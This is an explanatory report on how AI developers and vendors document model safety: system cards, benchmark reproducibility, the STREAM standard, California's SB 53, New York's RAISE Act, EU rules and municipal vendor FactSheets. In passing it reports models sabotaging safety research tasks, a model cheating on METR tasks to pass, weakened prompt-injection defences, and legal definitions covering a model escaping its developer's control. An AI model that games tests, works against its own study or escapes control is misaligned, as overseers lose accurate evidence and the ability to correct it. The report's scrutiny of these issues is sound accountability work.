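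Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, while others required very large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to customers. Publishing more detail would solve only part of this problem, since a university might still be unable to afford the tests. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It rated Anthropic higher than either company for its comparisons with competitors and for disclosing when test questions had leaked into training data, but found that Anthropic had stopped giving some details about such leaks.

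Simula was more critical of how Anthropic presented declines in safety. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which Anthropic reported in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to study it. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, and at handling conversations about self-harm. The researchers concluded that Anthropic had disclosed these declines quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

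A ratio of seven is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% would call for very different responses. Anthropic was also more open about self-harm than the criticism implies. In its summary of safeguard tests, Anthropic wrote that there had been "some regressions" on suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, had largely dealt with them. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a product's operator gives the model. If Larkfield, the invented chatbot vendor, built its housing assistant on the same model, it would have to write its own system prompt, so the county's residents would not automatically get the fix.

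### One test, three time horizons

Even when outsiders run a test, the result can depend on a scoring decision that most readers never see. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR collects software tasks, records how long skilled people take to do them, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

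In June 2026 METR ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes cheated, meaning it got a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR (2026) reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. The estimate is lower if those runs count as failures and higher if they count as successes. In eight-hour working days, the three figures are about a day and a half, nine days and nearly seven weeks. METR did not consider any of them robust.

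The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, even though the model, the tasks and the testers were the same. A developer with a threshold of 40 hours could have used a genuine METR number to report that the model was below the threshold or well above it. A model that cheats by finding an unintended route to a passing score has not shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at getting round obstacles, which matters in a cyber attack.

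### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to show whether a developer has reported enough for outsiders to judge a test. They developed it with advice from 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version applies to benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability and has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the developer should report |
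| --- | --- |
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The ability and the threat that the test concerns; the results that would show the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; their format and scoring; how the testers set and checked the grading criteria. For human graders: who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. For automated graders: the model used, the process and any comparison with other graders |
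| Elicitation (3) | The exact version tested; the safeguards active during the test, and any adjustments for them; the techniques used to draw out the model's ability |
| Performance (3) | Typical and best scores; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | With a human comparison: who took part, how they scored, and how the testers got their best work. Without one: the reason, and another point of comparison |
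| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would disprove it, and whether the developer said so in advance; predictions for future models; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; any notable disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to tests with a human comparison and others only to tests without one. A developer gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only its stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. For the number of questions, for example, the minimum is to say how many the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, it must also give the original total and explain how it chose the questions to get full credit. McCaslin and colleagues count only information in the model report itself, so that readers don't have to gather the evidence from several documents.

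Several criteria address Stein-Perlman's complaints. A developer that met all the criteria would have to state what score would have ruled out the danger and what would change its conclusion.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, so the developers could have improved their reports by copying one another. All three were weak on sample questions and elicitation conditions. The weakness on elicitation matters more, because readers can't interpret a low score without knowing those conditions.

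Like the transparency scores for whole companies, STREAM measures only reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. They did not write this version for human uplift trials or red teaming, which often test the real danger more directly than benchmarks do.

### How much secrecy the risks justify

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A published protocol for modifying a pathogen could help an attacker, and a description of an effective testing method could help a competitor. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, since later models may learn the answers in training.

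These reasons apply to only a small part of the information STREAM calls for. McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity specialists and people familiar with testing at the major companies, then changed or dropped criteria that these advisers considered too sensitive. In their sample question, they black out the pathogen, gene and protocol but leave enough to show how difficult the task is. The number of questions, the number of runs, the human score and the version tested would barely help an attacker.

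Under the proposal, a developer would show dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The developer would then lose no points for omitting the details. The proposal depends on the independent body having enough time and expertise to review the details rather than just confirm that it received them.

Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold a test score. It could justify withholding the exact prompts or the software that runs the test, which are the kinds of internal methods that Simula found behind Anthropic's best results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro described tests without giving the results, and that Anthropic sometimes did the same. Publishing a high biology score might help an attacker choose a model, but developers already advertise which of their models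 are best at science. Neither secrecy nor safety explains why a developer would not say what result would change its conclusion.

### When the tested version is not the released one

OpenAI tested early versions of GPT-4 and acknowledged that the released model was different. It documented a smaller difference between the tested and released models in its card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. As Samadi notes, OpenAI said it had evaluated a near-final version, and that the production model's performance might vary with its final parameters, system prompt and other features. It also described its results as a lower bound on the risk, since more prompting or further training could reveal more ability. These caveats show that the tested and released models differed, but not that the released model was more dangerous.

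A developer may also use test results from one version of a model to assess another. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI tested the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro separately only in particular areas and otherwise relied on results for GPT-5.5. Evaluators can get access to the released model, however. METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its June test, along with a "railfree" version that presumably lacked the usual safety restrictions.

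Testing a model without safeguards is the right way to learn the worst it could do, but the results don't describe what a customer will get. Anthropic used a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. Such results belong in a card if they are clearly labeled, but labels can be wrong. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic corrected several figures that used "Mythos" where they should have used "Fable". In November 2025 it corrected a more substantial error in the Opus 4.5 card. Anthropic had written that it trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, when it had also used the public test questions. The scores came from a separate set that it had not trained on. Anthropic listed both corrections in changelogs at the front of the cards, but a vendor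 that had already copied the original text into a bid might never see them.

Safeguards can change after release without any change to the model. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The June card's description of the product was then out of date. In September Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 had the "same" biology safeguards as Fable 5, presumably meaning the August version.

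Customers may not get the tested model for cyber tasks. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity requests from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. A county that chose Opus 5.5 because of the model's cyber scores would get most of its security answers from Opus 4.8, which has a separate card.

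## The missing Gemini 2.5 Pro model card and the laws on safety documents

In March 2025 Google released what it called its most capable model yet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a model card. No American law required one, so critics could accuse Google only of breaking its own promises. California has since made it a legal requirement to publish such documents, a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers who sell in the European Union must document their models for its regulators. All three sets of rules specify when a developer must produce a safety document more clearly than how much the document must contain.

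### Google's promises and its late card

At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments, including one to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), each report would cover the company's safety evaluations, serious limits on performance, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. It would include evaluations of dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to publish them.

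Google made similar promises twice more. In October 2023 it agreed to follow a G7 code of conduct under which developers report their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 it promised public transparency about its risk assessments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies would still share the withheld details with their home governments. They promised to explain whether and how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in assessing risk.

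Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 25 March 2025. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release "experimental" and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later. The spokesperson did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

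Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had only a brief section on safety tests. A longer version, published on 28 April, 34 days after the release, included results from specific dangerous-capability evaluations.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune that such failures were especially disappointing because the companies had volunteered to produce the reports. If developers kept failing, he said, lawmakers would have to write requirements that companies could not avoid. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments.

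### Whether a late or thin card breaks a promise

The 2023 terms that Nolan and Kahn quote contain no deadline, so on a literal reading Google kept its promise by publishing on day 34. But customers and outside researchers need a safety report most when they are deciding whether to use a new model, and a promise to report on each release is much less useful if the report can arrive a month later.

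The complaint about the card's content is stronger. Google had promised to include its dangerous-capability evaluations where it could responsibly publish them, but the card of 16 April included little information about safety testing of any kind. Google published more details twelve days later, so secrecy can't explain all of the omissions. The "experimental" label is also a weak excuse, because the promise covered public releases and Google was already offering the model to paying subscribers.

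Other developers faced the same questions that spring. OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for writing long research reports, weeks after launch. Critics called Meta's safety report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The 2023 terms give that argument some support, since they covered only models that advanced the state of the art, but the argument lets the developer decide which models need a report.

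Nobody could settle these disputes, because the promises named no judge and carried no penalty.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

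Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when or before it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A smaller developer's report does not have to mention any safety tests. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. A model card or system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

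If SB 53 had applied in March 2025, and if Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the computing threshold, Google would have been late with the model card on the day of release. Calling the release experimental would probably not have helped. Under SB 53, a model is deployed when its developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the access is primarily for developing or evaluating the model. Google could have argued that a public preview is a kind of evaluation, but that would be hard to defend for a product it offered to subscribers.

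A thin card is harder to challenge because the statute calls for "summaries" and sets no minimum length or level of detail. A developer could write that it had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons and found it below the company's threshold, and argue that this summarized an assessment and its result. It would not have to give the number of questions, the human score or the elicitation methods, all of which the STREAM standard calls for.

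Developers also have some control over when they must report again, because each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. The text of SB 53 does not make clear whether a change to the safeguards alone, such as Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology safeguards, would qualify as substantial.

The framework is a separate document in which a large developer describes how it handles ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of third parties and its internal governance. California does not choose the thresholds, but the developer must comply with the framework it has published or face a penalty. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

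A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as the reason for secrecy allows, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full text for five years. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's guide, warns companies that excessive redaction could undercut their disclosures. The state could demand the retained text if it later sues, but SB 53 provides for no routine inspection of the records behind a card.

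### False statements under SB 53

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about its management of that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban is not limited to transparency reports, so it could apply to a blog post, an interview or a bid for a government contract.

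The subject matter is much narrower. A risk is catastrophic only if the model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these kinds of conduct by the model:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
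- escaping the control of its developer or user.

Under this wording, the ban may not cover a false claim about how much a model helps a human hacker, because a person would be directing the attack. Many of the cyber claims in system cards are about that kind of help. The ban also does not cover claims about privacy, bias, self-harm or wrong advice, which matter most to a county buying a housing chatbot. Larkfield, the invented vendor, would not be a frontier developer, so the ban would not apply to it in any case.

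The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer cites a low score on a cyber test as evidence of low risk after outside researchers have published a far higher score for the same model. The developer's staff may honestly believe the claim, but the company would have trouble showing that the belief was reasonable. If nobody had published a better result, the exception would probably protect a developer whose weak elicitation had led it to a wrong conclusion.

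Legislators added the exception late, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty applies to each violation and depends on its severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a much smaller share. SB 53 sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, even though the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to them too.

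The attorney general will often need an insider to reveal that a model card is false. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against certain employees who report to the attorney general. The employees must be responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, and must have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection, which could matter for safety claims because a contract tester may know as much about a result as an employee does.

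### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having "High" cyber capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that at that level the framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research. The group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without these safeguards.

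OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that the extra safeguards were needed only for a model with both High cyber capability and the ability to act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored the bill, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

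OpenAI's defence is stronger against one possible violation of SB 53 than against another. If OpenAI had wrongly stated that it followed its framework, the law's good-faith exception would protect it as long as its reading of the framework was reasonable. But failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, and the exception covers only statements. To defend against that charge, OpenAI would need to show that its reading was correct.

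The Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with OpenAI's account of the release, which did not require testing the model or seeing confidential records. Outsiders can repeat that kind of check on any large developer, though a developer could make it harder by writing a vaguer framework. In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, which left the allegation without an official answer.

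### New York's RAISE Act

Much of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53 word for word. The transparency report, the provision on system cards, the rules on redaction, the ban on false statements and the good-faith exception are essentially the same in both.

New York's governor signed a tougher version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for each later one (previously $30 million), according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also adopted California's revenue test for large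 developers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Describes how a large developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" each subject |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of concluding, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
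| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement with the state and renew it at least every two years |
| Power to add reporting duties | None for transparency reports | A state office may consider further reporting or publication requirements |

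The words "in detail" apply to the framework, not the system card, so a New York developer could also publish a card with little detail. The rule-making power in the last row of the table may therefore matter more. The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, could use that power to ask for the test conditions that developers now leave out. California would probably need a new statute to do the same.

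The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state centre at Binghamton University will give the office technical help by independently evaluating advanced AI systems and helping to review the frameworks that companies submit. It also reports that an Illinois law requires compliance audits, unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

On 17 November 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise to investigators throughout her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It appears to be the first U.S. state enforcement team that works only on AI, but in late November it was still hiring lawyers, as reported in The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals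 Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

James had already asked AI workers in September to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity at their companies. Her office will probably depend on such reports because the RAISE Act, like SB 53, does not provide for routine inspections to compare system cards with test records.

Both states' laws leave gaps that affect government buyers. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency, so a federal contract could in principle override some of its disclosure duties. SB 53 also overrides any law that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 specifically to regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A county can probably still ask vendors questions before it buys, because a question in a tender is not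 a local law.

### Documentation in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's safety documentation is mainly for the regulator. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes their testing process and evaluation results, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. A European company like Larkfield could use that information to check its own claims before making them to a county. The article does not require a public model card, although providers must publish a summary of their training content.

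Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and evaluate the models, including through adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market, including its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. Google took 34 calendar days to publish its fuller card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a comparable delay would exceed that allowance.

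Signatories publish only a summary of the report, with sensitive details removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A public system card would therefore be enough only if it contained everything that the AI Office should receive. The AI Office can get more of the evidence than California's attorney general routinely does, but the public may get less than in California.

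Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules on general-purpose models. It can impose the same fine on a provider that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission's power to impose these fines took effect in August 2026.

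The provision on misleading information protects only the Commission, so a developer that published a misleading card but answered the Commission's questions truthfully would not be liable under it. SB 53 has a far smaller penalty, but its ban covers statements to the public as well as to the state.

### Comparing safety filings with other statements

The new laws may have a larger effect through lawsuits that other laws already allow. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, argue in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that every transparency report or incident report a company files creates a record that courts can compare with its marketing and its statements to investors. A company whose statements don't match could face claims under both an AI law and securities, fraud or consumer-protection law.

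Their main example is Cruise, the driverless-car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. But state and federal rules required it to report what had happened, and the full account became public after California suspended its permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court allowed key claims to proceed. The court found that the gap between the regulatory record and Cruise's public account was enough for the investors to allege, though they had not yet proved, both falsity and scienter, the state of mind that fraud law requires.

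Cruise executives had used "fully driverless" and "Level 4 autonomy" interchangeably to describe the cars, but the court also distinguished between the two phrases. Investors could not sue over "fully driverless", because the court thought reasonable people would take it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. They could sue over "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines Level 4 and the court could measure the cars against that definition.

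AI developers use many technical terms of this kind, such as "High" cyber capability and "below CB-2". Developers define most of these terms themselves instead of using an industry standard, so the comparison with Level 4 is imperfect. But a large developer must now publish its thresholds and explain how it assesses them. If it tells investors that a model is below a threshold, they can look up what the threshold means and check whether the system card supports the claim.

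Pao and colleagues give a hypothetical example about scope. A company's transparency report describes an incident-reporting system that covers one family of models. The chief executive then tells investors that the company has robust incident reporting for every system that customers build on those models. Each statement might seem unremarkable alone, but the first is evidence against the second.

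Internal records could also help investors show what executives knew. SB 53 requires large developers to let safety employees raise concerns anonymously and to share those concerns every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom an employee accuses. Connecticut has a similar rule. If a director later described the risks to investors as minor, a plaintiff who obtained the reports could argue that the director knew otherwise.

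Such cases are still rare. Pao and colleagues cite Cornerstone Research's count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up 7% from 2024 and 129% from 2023, which implies about 15 in 2024 and seven in 2023. The count includes suits over AI claims of every kind, and perhaps few of those suits involve safety claims.

The lawyers advise companies to write down the factual basis for each claim before making it and to use each term in the same sense everywhere, which would help readers too. But they also recommend plain, nontechnical language in public, because courts are less likely to measure it against a definition. Courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery, meaning promotional talk too vague to sue over. A company that follows the advice about plain language could replace a claim that outsiders can check with an uncheckable one, which would reduce its legal risk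 without making its claims more accurate.

Pao and colleagues write mainly about investors, but a government buyer can make the same comparison before signing a contract. If a vendor writes in its bid that a model "has no dangerous cyber capabilities", but the developer's system card treats the model as High in that area, a purchasing officer can find the conflict without testing the model. The officer does need to know which model and version the vendor's product uses.

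## Vendor fact sheets in US city and county purchasing

The California and New York laws on safety documents cover only the developers of very large models, but cities and counties also buy AI from companies with a few dozen employees. Many cities and counties ask these vendors to fill out the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, a form with 22 open-ended questions. Vendors answer voluntarily, and many of their answers are public. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete, so each buyer has to decide whether the answers are accurate, or even meaningful.

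### How the FactSheet works

San José proposed the GovAI Coalition after vendors hesitated to tell the city how their products handled privacy and data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page. About 50 agencies met in November 2023, and the coalition published the FactSheet in March 2024. By August 2025 it had more than 850 member agencies.

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* covers a product's purpose, training data, test data, test conditions, current performance and biases. Vendors must also describe when the product performs poorly and what errors it makes, and say whether anyone has studied its accuracy or bias. Complete answers would give a county most of what it needs to judge a claim about accuracy.

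The form is less useful for safety claims, because no question directly covers attempts to make the product misbehave. It also calls for only a "general description" of the underlying model and gives "large language model" as an example. A vendor can therefore complete the form without naming the model, and an officer who wanted to compare the bid with the developer's system card would have to ask the vendor for the name.

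Purchasing officers can't compare FactSheets the way shoppers compare nutrition labels, because each vendor chooses what to measure, while food manufacturers all report the same quantities in the same units. A 2024 article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, co-written by a San José employee, likened some of the form's contents to nutrition facts. An earlier template, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, included a sample form, which the coalition took from IBM, for a fictitious company's audio classifier. The sample lists a public dataset, three scores and one likely source of bias that remains unexamined. An officer who reads that the classifier's "mean average precision" is 0.357 can't tell whether that is good, because the sample gives no other system's score for comparison.

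That template also included a warning to vendors that their answers "may be made publicly available". The GovAI Coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms and planned to let agencies add reports on products they had used. According to the coalition's intake form, vendors that joined the registry pledged to complete a FactSheet for each AI system they intended to sell to governments and to keep it up to date. No law requires this, and slides from before the launch show that the coalition let each agency decide whether to adopt the form formally.

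### What 39 completed forms contained

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined the 39 completed forms that the coalition had received by October 2025, including some that were not public. The team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and attended coalition meetings.

Two researchers scored the forms independently with a rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology, then resolved disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 meant partial information, and 3 meant a substantive answer. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for and where they should not be used, and 16 of the 39 forms scored 3 on this.

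Twenty-two forms scored 1 on training data. One vendor wrote that its datasets were "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. Ten forms scored 2, including one for a tool that reviews building permits. Its vendor had trained it on old project files from municipal permitting departments but did not name the municipalities, so a rural county could not tell whether the files resembled its own.

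Vendors disclosed even less about testing, and no answer about performance metrics scored 3. Twenty-one forms reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer could not repeat a test or compare rival products on the same questions.

Kuehnert and colleagues report in one passage that 22 forms received the lowest score for evaluation and in another that 21 did, and their appendix does not show which is correct. They also say the template has 23 questions, but it has 22, not counting the boxes for the vendor and product names. Neither discrepancy changes the finding that more than half the forms contained almost no information about test results.

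Like the audits of model cards, this study measured what vendors disclosed, not whether it was true, because the researchers did not test the products. They report high initial agreement between the two scorers but give no statistic for it. The rubric was designed for vendor documents in general, so the researchers had to decide which questions corresponded to each part of it. They were specialists in AI evaluation, and a purchasing officer might learn less from the same answers. All the vendors had chosen to submit a form, and those that didn't submit one may be less open, though the study can't establish that.

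### Reading one vendor's answer

One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". This is more informative than most performance answers because it includes a number, but it lacks most of the five parts of a full claim.

| Part | What the answer tells the buyer | What the buyer still needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | Nothing about the version or the underlying model | Whether the county will get the version that the vendor tested |
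| Test | The vendor ran it | How many questions there were, where they came from, and who judged the answers |
| Result | 90% | What the wrong answers were about |
| Standard | Nothing | How often the county's staff, or a rival product, would answer the same questions correctly |
| Conclusion | Nothing explicit, though it implies that the product is accurate | Whether 90% is good enough for the county's purpose |

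An accuracy score is more precise when it is based on more questions. If a product answers nine out of ten questions correctly, it scores 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to almost 100%. If it answers 900 out of 1,000 correctly, the score is the same, but the interval runs from about 88% to 92%, provided that the questions were independent and resembled those that residents ask.

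Even when a 90% accuracy figure is precise, whether it is acceptable depends on which answers are wrong. Suppose Larkfield, the invented chatbot vendor, sells the county an assistant that answers 20,000 questions a year with 90% accuracy. Residents would get 2,000 wrong answers a year. The county might accept these if most were about office hours, but not if they told eligible families that they did not qualify for housing benefits.

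Safety claims were often vaguer than this. One vendor wrote that its thoughtful design "ensures you can use AI safely, responsibly, and ethically", but gave no test, result or standard to support the claim. An official therefore could not disprove it and had no reason to believe it.

### Why vendors disclose so little

Marketing is part of the explanation. Since the registry is public, a FactSheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its FactSheet. Another answered the question about performance by reporting a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That figure would interest a manager, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the reports contain. Some buyers encourage such answers. A finance specialist in one city told the researchers that technical details did not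 matter as long as the product solved the problem.

A candid vendor may also lose sales. One workplace chatbot's vendor claimed "high accuracy" without giving a figure, while another's reported a precision of 79.5%, below its target of 90%. The researchers scored the more specific answer higher, but an official comparing the two products could easily prefer the one with "high accuracy".

Vendors also worry that anything they write to a government agency may reach a competitor, because public-records laws let anyone request the agency's documents. One vendor described its methods as "our edge". This is a good reason to withhold prompt wording or fine-tuning details, but the number of test questions would hardly help a rival copy the product. A poor score could embarrass the vendor and help a rival's sales staff, but it is not a trade secret.

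Legal caution has a similar effect, since vague assurances are safer in court than specific figures, as the lawyers at Cooley pointed out.

Finally, many vendors build on other companies' models and cannot find out how those models were trained. A vendor whose product runs on GPT-4, for example, can't list the training data. Some vendors suggested adding standard options to the form for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT". This small change would help, because officers would know which system card to read. But reliance on another company's model does not explain the missing test results, since Larkfield could test its own chatbot with 500 questions about housing benefits without knowing anything about the training data.

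### What city staff do with the answers

Detailed answers would not help a buyer who could not interpret them. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 19 employees who oversaw AI purchases in seven cities. One employee's department asked vendors for their R-squared value, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but she said her colleagues did not know what value would be good enough. Existing guidance was little help because it left each city to set its own thresholds.

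The interviews support asking vendors standard questions. Employees reported that vendors often did not volunteer basic facts. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it might give false information. The FactSheet mentions hallucinations, so a team that used it would at least have raised the subject.

Vendors often refused to complete FactSheets or to answer particular questions, citing intellectual property. Three employees asked for accuracy figures for different demographic groups and were turned down. Whether a refusal stopped a purchase depended on the authority of the person asking. In one city, where every AI purchase needed a reviewer's approval and "proprietary" was not an acceptable answer, an IT director rejected a product because the vendor would not give basic information about its performance. In other cities, reviewers could not block purchases,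 and many went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

A city may also never send the form. Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities acquire most of their AI without competitive bidding. Staff pay for cheap subscriptions with a city purchasing card, use free tools, accept donated software, or join a contract that another government has already negotiated. The city then usually accepts the vendor's terms unchanged. Three of the seven cities had set up separate AI reviews, which can also cover free and cheap tools.

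Some cities do their own testing. Staff in one large city wanted to know whether their gunshot detection system still worked, but the vendor provided no test results or advice on how to get them, so the staff developed their own metrics. Other employees thought testing was the vendor's job or doubted their city could manage it. Cities usually had to sign a contract before they could use a product, which made it hard to check the vendor's claims beforehand.

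These interviews ended in June 2024, three months after the FactSheet came out. Large cities are overrepresented among the seven. Three of the researchers also worked on the later study of completed forms, so the two papers are not fully independent, though they used different evidence. Buyers struggled to interpret numbers, according to the interviews, and vendors seldom provided any on the forms.

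### Buyers who cannot follow up

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review. That answer does not establish that the product is fair, but the county can then ask who reviews what. The researchers advise local governments not to base a rigorous technical evaluation on the form, and advise the coalition not to certify products based only on vendors' answers. They recommend combining the form with independent audits, pilots and tests.

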